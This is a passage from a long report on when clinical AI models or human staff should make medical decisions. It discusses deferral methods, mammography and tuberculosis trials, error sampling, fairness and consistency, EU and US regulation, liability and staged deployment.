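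When there are few past cases, the estimate for any one score is unreliable, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Dvijotham and colleagues compared this with searching for the cut-offs that had worked best on past cases. The two methods gave almost the same results on large datasets, but smoothing did better on a small American dataset with only a few dozen cancers.

The table shows some of their results. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom each method detected, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the method cleared.

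| Sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, two readers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, AI system 1 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, AI system 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

On the British mammograms, CoDoC also reduced the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. It sent more of the women over 70 to radiologists, who did better than the AI in that group, even though it had no information about age.

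The tuberculosis results are more relevant to a model that already beats people. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial AI systems on X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh, using half for training and half for testing. All five did better than the radiologists, but sending the radiologists about one X-ray in three still improved system 1's specificity by 2.7 points without a significant loss of sensitivity. Two others also improved.

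CoDoC did not significantly improve the two most accurate systems. With system 5, it cleared more healthy people but missed more people with tuberculosis. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC send radiologists the cases from up to ten separate score ranges and learn from the test cases themselves. Even with this advantage, it barely improved on the AI alone. So as a model gets better, its confidence score may eventually stop identifying any group of cases that people decide better. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for an audit.

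All these results come from simulations on past cases. The radiologists had read the images as part of a normal workload, and they might do better or worse if they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

CoDoC leaves the AI unchanged, whereas "learning to defer" trains a model to make decisions and, at the same time, to choose which cases to pass to a person. The training data include the right answer and a person's decision for each case. The model gets a penalty of 1 if it keeps a case and answers wrongly. If it passes the case on, it gets a small penalty c for the person's time, plus 1 if the person was wrong. With c at 0.1, passing on a case is worthwhile only if the person's chance of error is more than ten percentage points lower than the model's. Because the model learns to make decisions under the same penalties, it can specialise in the cases that people find hard.

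Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added information about the uncertainty of the model's predictions to learning to defer. In one test, detecting fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, ordinary learning to defer referred 69% of patients to a person and the new version referred 36%. Both scored 0.96 on a measure that combines sensitivity and precision. Even 36% is a lot of work for a hospital that hoped to automate most decisions. Learning to defer also requires access to the model's training, which a hospital that buys a commercial model rarely has.

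The AI could instead take over the cases that people are unsure about. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested several such arrangements on past mammograms. The AUC rose from 0.83 for radiologists alone to 0.88 when the researchers combined the radiologists' decisions with the AI's in uncertain cases. This arrangement may suit a hospital that isn't ready to let a model decide most cases, but if the model is also better on the clear cases, the hospital gives up that advantage.

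### Dividing the work in breast screening

The largest randomised test of dividing work by an AI's score is the Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the scores and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

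This risk score estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, not how likely the AI is to be wrong. MASAI therefore assigned extra readers to the scans most likely to show cancer, whereas CoDoC sends people the cases they are likely to judge better than the AI would.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, and took 44% fewer readings with no significant increase in false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gave the final results, which cover cancers found between screenings after a woman has been told her mammogram was normal. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76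 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't establish that interval cancers fell.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, with the AI and 93 without it. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only about 11. The next screening might have found many of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer earlier can still help a woman, but the AI probably prevented fewer dangerous misses than the gain in sensitivity suggests.

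MASAI didn't test an audit in which the model decides most cases, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The AI also helped the radiologists spot cancers, so the trial can't separate that benefit from the benefit of dividing the work. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening, but only 45% of interval cancers, had a risk score of 10. If people had read only the mammograms that scored 10, they would have missed at least a tenth of the cancers that screening normally finds.

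A Spanish trial of 31,301 women came closer to such an audit. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AI alone cleared the mammograms it rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers compared this with ordinary double reading of the same mammograms. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 64% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. However, it called back 15% more women for further tests, an increase above the trial's limit.

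*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how the GEMINI study used AI to catch cases that people had dismissed. Radiologists first made a decision without seeing the AI's opinion. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have called back, two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious areas marked. They reviewed 1,345 such cases and called back 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. The review could add callbacks but not cancel any, so it couldn't cause additional missed cancers. However, the senior readers had to spend time reading about 122 mammograms for each cancer found, and 44 of the women they called back turned out not to have cancer.

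### Whether anyone has used incoherence

None of these systems decides who should judge a case by testing whether the model contradicts itself:

| System | What determines who decides | Who decides the other cases | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Confidence score | The AI | Past cases |
| Liu and colleagues' method | Learned choice, using uncertainty | The AI | Past cases |
| MASAI | Risk score | One radiologist instead of two | Randomised trial |
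| Spanish trial | Risk score | The AI | Live, alongside ordinary reading |
| GEMINI | Disagreement between the AI and people | The original readers | Live |

It is hard to find a published study that sent cases to people because a model contradicted itself, and then measured whether decisions improved. Han and colleagues measured how well disagreement over 20 runs identified errors in ultrasound cases, but sent none of the cases to a doctor. A pilot study with eight patients, *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, ran a language model three times on each child's walking data. For each item, the model could answer yes, no or that more information was needed. The researchers accepted any answer that at least two runs gave, and marked the item as inconclusive if all three differed. This resembles the flagging step of an audit, but the test was very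 loose, because an item still passed when one of the three runs gave a different answer.

The lack of studies partly reflects the kind of AI that hospitals have used longest. Image-reading systems usually give the same image the same score every time, so repeating the request would add no information. With language models, disagreement between runs may be more useful than stated confidence, as it was for Gemini 3 Pro in Han and colleagues' test. CoDoC's method doesn't require a confidence score. A hospital could instead give it the level of disagreement among six answers, and use past cases to estimate how often the model and the doctors were right at each level. This would be a fairly cheap first test, needing only old cases with known outcomes and the doctors' original decisions.

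### The errors no flag catches

In the example with 1,000 patients, even a perfect reviewer would leave 40 errors, because they are in the 900 cases she never decides. These include the mistakes that the model repeats in every run and with every wording. Systems that use risk scores have the same problem. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 2019 study of past mammograms, estimated what would happen if radiologists stopped reading the ones that an AI gave low scores. One cut-off would leave 47% of the mammograms unread, including 7% of those with cancer. A stricter cut-off would leave 17% unread, including 1% of those with cancer.

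A hospital can't estimate how many errors the flag misses from the flagged cases, because those were chosen for being unusual. It needs to check a random sample of the unflagged ones. If 900 unflagged cases contain 40 errors, a sample of 100 will contain about four, and finding four errors in 100 cases would mean the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. A larger sample need not add much to the daily workload. A hospital with 20,000 patients a year would have about 18,000 unflagged cases, and checking one in 20 would give a sample of 900. If 40 of those were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 6%, which would mean the flag was catching roughly 43% to 60% of the model's errors.

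The sampled cases can go into the same list as the flagged ones, so that the doctor doesn't know which are which. Her opinion alone is not reliable enough to judge the model by. Suppose she is right on 80% of the unflagged cases, and her errors are independent of the model's. She would then disagree with the model on about 23 of every 100, even though the model is wrong on only about four. If the hospital counted every disagreement as an error by the model, its estimate of the model's error rate would be about five times too high. A panel of doctors or a check on what later happened to the patient would be more reliable. MASAI's count of interval cancers is a check on later outcomes, and it covered every woman in the trial rather than a sample.

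If some patients are at greater risk, the hospital can sample them more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. For example, it might check half of the unflagged patients with chest pain and a twentieth of the others. Each error found among the chest-pain patients then counts as two, and each error found among the others counts as 20. If the hospital finds six errors in the first group and 15 in the second, it should estimate 12 errors among patients with chest pain and 300 among the others, or 312 in total.

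## Equal treatment, reasons and the law

So far, a model's contradictions have mattered because of the errors they cause or reveal, but they can also lead to unequal treatment. Suppose two patients with the same symptoms write to a hospital, and its model offers one an appointment but tells the other to rest at home because she described her symptoms more casually. If she complains, the hospital can reply that the model makes fewer mistakes than its nurses did, but that doesn't explain why she got worse treatment than the other patient.

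If she needed an appointment, the model made a mistake by refusing it, and she could complain about that even if the other patient had never written. The hospital's reply is a reasonable answer to this part of her complaint, because nurses would have made more such mistakes. The rest of her complaint is that she was treated worse than the other patient, and a lower error rate doesn't answer that. But in medicine the mistake is usually more serious than the inequality, which the hospital could remove by refusing the other patient too, without helping anybody.

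The comparison between similar cases matters more in court. Suppose the law lets a judge either jail or release defendants with a certain charge and record. Jailing one and releasing another because their files are worded differently may involve no error, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the unequal treatment. The jailed defendant has still lost his freedom because of the wording.

### Treating like cases alike

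The principle that like cases deserve like treatment goes back at least to Aristotle. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2012) expresses it as a mathematical condition. The measure d(x, y) is how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, from 0 (no difference) to 1. M(x) gives the probability of each decision the system could make about person x, and D measures the distance between two such sets of probabilities. The system treats individuals fairly if, for every pair of people, the probabilities differ by no more than the people do: D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

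For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the gap between the two people's chances of a yes. If a model offers one patient an appointment in 90% of runs and another in 60%, the gap is 0.3, so the condition holds only if the difference between the patients, d, is at least 0.3. If they have the same medical condition but describe it differently, d is 0 and their chances must be equal.

Because the condition compares chances rather than outcomes, it permits run-to-run variation but not sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model recommends a transfusion in 40% of runs for every patient in a certain clinical state. Two identical patients may get opposite treatments, but they had the same chance, as in a fair lottery. If the rate is instead 40% for patients who write formally and 20% for those who write casually, their chances are unequal. Fixing the random seed can make this worse, because each wording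 then always gets the same decision. Two patients who used to have equal chances may end up with chances of 0 and 1 because their wording differs.

The hard part is choosing d. Dwork and colleagues assume that somebody supplies it, but people disagree about which differences matter, such as whether a patient who lives alone should get an appointment sooner. A hospital can start testing its model before settling every such question, using pairs of descriptions that everyone accepts as equivalent. A good rewording check needs these pairs anyway.

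### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an employer or lender doesn't wrong the people it misjudges merely by using an arbitrary algorithm. By "arbitrary" they mean that the algorithm serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. A bank that rejects good borrowers because they went to a certain college loses money, but it has no duty to borrowers to be good at making money. The borrowers would have a complaint if the bank rejected them because of their race, or if it had promised to apply different criteria.

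Creel and Hellman deal with the like-cases principle in the same way. Two applicants are alike only relative to some purpose, such as finding people who will repay a loan. A tool that treats two equally reliable borrowers differently serves that purpose less well than it could, which is mainly a problem for the bank.

This argument is less convincing for a hospital or a court. Creel and Hellman limit it to fields where nothing prescribes the criteria, but a doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interests and a judge has to apply the law. They also assume that an algorithm always gives the same result for the same input, which is often false of language models. A patient whose treatment depends on her tone therefore has a stronger complaint than their borrower.

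A defender of the model can reply that people are arbitrary too, since noise audits show that a decision often depends on who makes it. If staff treat like cases differently more often than the model does, the like-cases principle is a reason to use the model.

But one model can replace many different people, and then the same mistakes can recur wherever it is used. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the mistakes are independent, about ten people are rejected by all three employers. If the employers use the same model and it always gives the same applicant the same answer, all three reject the same 1,000 people. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, but with the shared model a hundred times as many qualified people are rejected by all three.

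Creel and Hellman think an arbitrary rule wrongs people when it shuts them out of most jobs or loans, because excluding someone that widely needs a justification and an arbitrary rule doesn't have one. They cite a report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same firm's tool to screen candidates. Buying from different firms may not help if the firms train their models on the same data. In the test of 15 models on Colombian law, models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

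Their remedy is to add randomness. If several models are about equally good but reject different people, an employer can pick one at random for each decision, so that no qualified applicant always fails. Run-to-run variation could have a similar effect, so it is one of the few kinds of incoherence with a benefit. Sensitivity to wording has no such benefit, because someone who writes casually to one employer will probably write casually to all. If people who write that way come mostly from one ethnic group or social class, the result may also be discriminatory.

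Randomness helps only people who can apply again. If the model sends home a man who is having a heart attack, it doesn't help him that the model would have called an ambulance on another run. Hospitals should therefore be less willing than employers to accept random variation, except where the options are equally good.

### Inconsistency that a reason explains

Tests of language models' moral judgments usually count inconsistency as a fault. *SaGE* (2024) asked models the same moral questions in different words and found that even the best models of the time answered inconsistently. Accuracy and consistency weren't directly related, and changing how the models sampled their words didn't make them more consistent. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) told models which school of ethics to follow and gave them scenarios that differed only slightly. Several leading models still judged them inconsistently.

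In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each one, inconsistency in models is sometimes justified and even desirable. They consider consistency a good default, but think a model may depart from it when recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify doing so and the model makes those reasons transparent. They consider recent benchmarks misguided for treating consistency as good without qualification. *Inconsistency in Ethics* (2020) similarly argued that inconsistency can be a constructive part of people's moral lives.

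Suppose a model offers an early appointment to one patient and asks another with the same symptoms to wait. If the first lives alone and the second has a family to watch over him, there is a reason for the difference, even though the decisions look inconsistent based on symptoms alone. If the only difference is that the first patient used more exclamation marks, there is no good reason. Nearly all the contradictions that researchers find by repeating or rewording a case also lack a good reason, so Stenseke and colleagues' argument doesn't justify them. The argument is stronger against tests like *Incoherent by Design*, because a slight difference between two scenarios can be morally important.

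A language model can produce a plausible reason for either answer, so transparency is not enough. The hospital also has to check that the stated reason caused the two decisions to differ. It can add "lives alone" to the second patient's description, remove it from the first's, and run the model several times on each. If living alone was the real reason, the two decisions should swap. The model should also give the same weight to living alone in other patients' cases.

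A patient can contest a real reason. The second patient might point out that his family is away, or argue that living alone shouldn't matter. If the decision depended on his punctuation, he has nothing to argue against, and he probably won't find out that it did.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act entitles people to an explanation of an AI system's role when an organisation makes a decision that seriously affects them on the basis of certain high-risk systems. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes this right as essential for accountability and redress. But an explanation of one decision can't reveal unequal treatment. To detect that, the patient would need to know what answer the model gave someone like her, or would have given her if she had worded her message differently.

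artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which this right took effect. However, the EU has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful how much use anyone can make of the right yet.

The Act's main requirements on human oversight are in Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and interpret its output and "disregard, override or reverse" it. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

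Under the article, oversight should be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and a person doesn't have to approve every decision. A case-by-case audit could therefore be lawful if staff can also step in on cases that no test has flagged. A hospital that forbade all overrides would have trouble meeting the requirement, even if its data showed that overrides did more harm than good.

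Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that the Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is, as far as they know, the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They see two main problems with it. The duty falls on the developer, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and the way that organisation works is one of its causes. The duty is also hard to enforce, because to prove that an overseer deferred too much, a regulator would have to know the right decision, which is often impossible.

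Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much, since even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. A regulator could do this by requiring hospitals to plant errors among the model's decisions and report how many their reviewers catch.

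The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This seems to mean stable performance over time rather than coherent decisions. A model that is correct for 92% of patients every month performs consistently in that sense, even if it contradicts itself on 8% of them.

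Another paragraph addresses inconsistency more directly, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people (wording from artificialintelligenceact.eu). A patient's choice of words could count as such an interaction. But the paragraph sets no limit on how often a model may contradict itself. Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't require them to state its rate of pairwise disagreement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

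Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 15 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, criminal justice and emergency triage | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
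| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

So a private hospital that buys a triage model now may never have to meet these requirements unless the model's design changes significantly. Until they apply, the most relevant European rule is probably Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them. A hospital that wanted to use a model without any human review would have to qualify for one of these exceptions.

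### What American law requires

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers what the agency is likely to do.

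Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must offer recommendations to a health professional instead of replacing or directing her judgment. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation herself, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients is a device, and a model that makes triage decisions on its own is, in effect, a device too.

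The FDA also considers whether the professional has time to check the software's output, because it says automation bias is worse when a decision is urgent. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can be exempt from regulation, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't.

Under the guidance, software that gives a single recommendation doesn't strictly qualify for the exemption, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

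A consistency check could help with this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's conflicting recommendations for Landon and colleagues' anaemic patient suggest either that both options are reasonable or that the model can't reliably identify the right one. Either way, the software shouldn't present one answer as the only appropriate choice.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe how they tested the software and mention groups of patients for whom its performance varies a lot. It doesn't recommend testing whether the software gives the same patient the same advice twice. The exemption also depends on a doctor reviewing recommendations one at a time, which is a poor way to find incoherence.

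### Why requiring human oversight may fail

Ben Green criticized such rules more generally in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made by a machine alone, requiring that people be free to overrule the machine, and requiring that human involvement be "meaningful".

Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The evidence that oversight often lowers a good model's accuracy supports him. He adds that the policies can cause harm even when the overseers themselves don't, because promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker who missed the error rather than on the people who built or bought the system.

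Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that experiments support the form of human oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

He wrote about governments, but his proposal would suit a hospital too. If a hospital says that its doctors will catch the model's mistakes, it should have measured how many they catch. The requirement could also be awkward for critics of automation, because a hospital might find that its model does better with fewer overrides. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and a regulator could interpret that word to mean that such evidence is needed.

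### Licensing a model like a doctor

In a *JAMA* article dated 29 April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose using autonomous clinical AI for some kinds of care. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) describes such AI as systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each one. Bergman and his colleagues start from the shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI assisting clinicians can stretch the existing supply only so far, so only AI that works alone can fill the gap.

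Under the plan, a model would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision, as newly qualified doctors do, with clinicians reviewing its cases. After that it could get a licence for a limited set of tasks in a particular setting. For example, it might take patients' histories and recommend next steps in a rural clinic but not prescribe drugs. It would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its licence. The licence would last one or two years, and a new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the scheme.

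The idea builds on an earlier proposal by Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025). *Software as a Medical Practitioner* noted that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, whereas a language model can attempt almost anything. A licence for specified tasks suits such a model better than approval of a single function, and the supervised period would provide local evidence, which a score on written cases can't.

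But the scheme as Bergman describes it could easily miss incoherence. Each exam question appears once, in one wording, and Du and colleagues found that a model's score may not show how often its answers change. During supervision, clinicians would also see each case only once. The examiners could fix this with little extra work by repeating and rewording a sample of the questions and limiting how often two answers to the same question may differ, especially for emergencies.

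Licensing also treats a model as if it were one doctor. A licensed doctor's blind spot affects her own patients, but a licensed model's could affect patients in every clinic that uses it. This is Creel and Hellman's worry applied to medicine. It is a reason to license several different models, and to repeat the tests when a developer updates one instead of waiting for the licence to expire.

Congress hasn't created such an office, and states are taking different approaches. According to Penn LDI, Utah now allows AI to prescribe some drugs, while California prohibits insurers from using AI to deny coverage. Bergman advises hospitals not to wait for federal rules. He considers it essential that they test models on their own patients, because a vendor's good results may not hold for those patients.

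### Liability for following or rejecting advice

When a patient sues, the court usually asks whether the doctor provided the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in *JAMA* in 2019 that doctors are therefore legally safest using AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If a doctor follows unusual advice and the patient suffers, she may be liable even if the AI is right more often than standard care is. If she rejects good but unusual advice and gives standard care, the law generally protects her.

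In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment on how jurors might judge doctors who receive advice from an AI. Each of the 2,000 American adults who took part read about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors who accepted a recommendation of standard care less harshly than those who rejected it. They were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected a recommendation of non-standard care.

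In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people who read about a radiologist accused of missing an abnormality were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected it. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms weakened this effect.

Both experiments used short written scenarios and asked for individual opinions, so they don't show what a real jury would decide after hearing lawyers and expert witnesses. But if doctors expect jurors to blame them for disagreeing with a machine, they have another reason to defer to it. They would then override it less often, even when they had information that the model didn't have.

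In these experiments, the AI gave one fixed recommendation. With an incoherent model, either side's lawyers could run the patient's case again and might get the opposite advice. The model's original advice would then be weak evidence, whether for a doctor who followed it or for a patient suing a doctor who rejected it. Hospitals should keep the exact version, settings and input, because a court would need them to know what the model would have advised at the time.

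The case-by-case audit has an advantage if a patient later sues over a flagged case, because the record will show that the model's answers were split and that the doctor, who hadn't seen them, had no advice to reject. When the model decides a case alone, there is no doctor's decision for a court to judge. Bergman says that under the licensing plan the institution using the model would carry real responsibility. That seems right for an audit too, since the hospital chose the model and set the threshold that kept the case from a doctor.

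## Choosing a policy and watching it in use

A hospital that has tested a model and its staff still has to choose who makes the decisions. Choosing whoever makes the fewest errors can be a mistake if some errors do much more harm than others.

### Counting harm instead of errors

Suppose the 1,000 patients in the earlier example have come for emergency triage. The audit again sends 100 of them to a doctor. The hospital considers a missed emergency as bad as 20 needless referrals, so it multiplies the number of missed emergencies by 20 and adds the number of needless referrals.

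| Who decides | Missed emergencies | Needless referrals | Errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20 | 60 | 80 | 460 |
| Staff | 10 | 190 | 200 | 390 |
| Audit | 12 | 58 | 70 | 298 |

The model makes fewer than half as many errors as the staff but does more harm, because it misses twice as many emergencies. The ranking depends on how bad a missed emergency is:

| Needless referrals as bad as one missed emergency | Harm, model | Harm, staff | Harm, audit |
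|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 240 | 118 |
| 20 | 460 | 390 | 298 |
| 100 | 2,060 | 1,190 | 1,258 |

The model does less harm than the staff if a missed emergency is less bad than 13 needless referrals. The staff do less harm than the audit if a missed emergency is worse than 66 needless referrals.

Clinicians may not agree on such a number. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists rated how serious the consequences of various wrong answers would be, and their ratings agreed hardly more often than chance. A hospital should therefore agree on a range of weights before it sees the results, then check whether the same policy is best across the whole range. Here, the audit would be best whether clinicians chose a weight of 10 or 50.

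Counting staff time also changes the totals. If each of the doctor's 100 reviews counts as half a needless referral, the audit's total rises from 298 to 348. The hospital must then count the staff's time in the same way. If each of their 1,000 decisions also counts as half a needless referral, the staff's total rises from 390 to 890, far worse than the model's 460.

A test on 1,000 patients may also be too small to show whether the staff do less harm than the model. Suppose the staff and the model had five missed emergencies and 20 needless referrals in common. Leaving staff time aside, the difference in harm is 70, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −110 to 250 because each missed emergency is weighted so heavily. The hospital would need about 6,400 patients to distinguish a difference of this size from chance.

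### What favours each policy

The choice depends on seven things that a hospital can measure or find out:

| What to find out | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Errors of each kind, for the model and the staff | Who does less harm |
| Pairwise disagreement, for the model and the staff | Who treats like cases more alike, and how many cases a flag would mark |
| Accuracy of the model and the doctors on suspect cases | Whether review helps |
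| Cost of a review | How many cases are worth reviewing |
| Whether the hospital can undo a decision in time | How much weight an error deserves |
| Whether anyone gains from a wrong decision | Whether testers should try to trick the model |
| Whether people are owed equal treatment | Whether contradictions matter even when they add no errors |

Using the model unchanged makes most sense when it does less harm than the staff and the hospital can correct its errors in time. Suppose a nurse phones every patient sent home, whether by the model or by staff, and the call halves the average harm of a missed emergency. Each miss then counts as 10 instead of 20. The model's total falls to 260 and the staff's to 290, so the model now does less harm. Using a model unchanged is unsuitable if applicants can get what they want by rewording a request. A court should also reject this policy if the model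 treats similar cases less consistently than the judges do, even if it makes fewer errors.

Overrides make sense when staff often know something the model doesn't. Given the weights, a nurse who refers a patient the model would send home reduces expected harm as long as the patient's chance of having an emergency is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. To send home a patient the model would refer, a nurse must be more than 95% sure that he doesn't have an emergency. A hospital could therefore let any nurse make a decision more urgent but require a second opinion before anyone makes it less urgent. If its records show that overrides still do more harm than good, it should restrict them as far as the law allows.

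An audit works only if the flag finds harmful errors and the doctor does less harm than the model on the flagged cases. It is a poor choice if the model repeats its worst errors every time.

The hospital should also compare the audit with a simpler rule, which is to refer every flagged patient without a review. In the example, suppose that 20 of the 100 flagged patients have emergencies, and that the model missed ten of these and ten more among the other patients. Referring all 100 prevents the ten flagged misses but results in 80 needless referrals. Adding the ten remaining misses and the model's 30 needless referrals among the other patients brings the total harm to 310. That is slightly worse than the audit if doctors' time is ignored, but better if each review counts as more than 0.12 of a needless referral.

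Keeping the staff in charge is the right choice if they do less harm than any alternative would, or if the hospital can't yet tell whether they do.

### A silent trial

Before using a model in patient care, a hospital can run it without showing anyone its answers. Staff decide as usual while the software records what the model would have decided. *AI as an intervention* recommends these silent trials because they show how a model behaves in real conditions without influencing care.

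*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at GOSH, a children's hospital. A model predicted how long each heart patient would stay, and the software stored its predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. The trial covered 1,052 admissions in six months. That may be enough for a model that predicts length of stay, but a triage service that needed 6,400 patients would take about three years to reach that number at the same rate. Most triage services see patients much faster, and a hospital with a slower service could share a trial with others.

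A silent trial is also a good time to measure incoherence. The software can run each real message several times and in several wordings, and the hospital can try different thresholds for an audit without affecting where patients are sent. The hospital should still follow up the patients its staff send home, to learn which decisions were right.

The trial can't show how people will respond to the model. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation in which an AI read chest X-rays but radiologists never saw its output. The team used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents. Hiding the output eliminated the risk of automation bias but also prevented the team from measuring it.

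Hospitals have little formal guidance on designing these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in use, cites another review that found none. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that the developer not change the model during the trial and that the hospital record how often the model is used on patients unlike those it was built for.

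### Releasing the model in stages

Utah is testing a staged release with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The AI asks patients about their symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then decides whether to renew. It can't start a new treatment or handle controlled drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, clinicians check a random sample.

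According to Healthesystems, the first phase was to cover 250 patients and the second the next 1,000. If the AI made no serious errors with the first 250 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, the highest plausible rate would be about 0.24%. That is a good reason to keep reviewing every case in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase, which would provide much less evidence.

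In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They agreed with 69% of its refusals and considered the rest too cautious. If a missed danger is much worse than a needless visit to a doctor, a hospital would want some excess caution.

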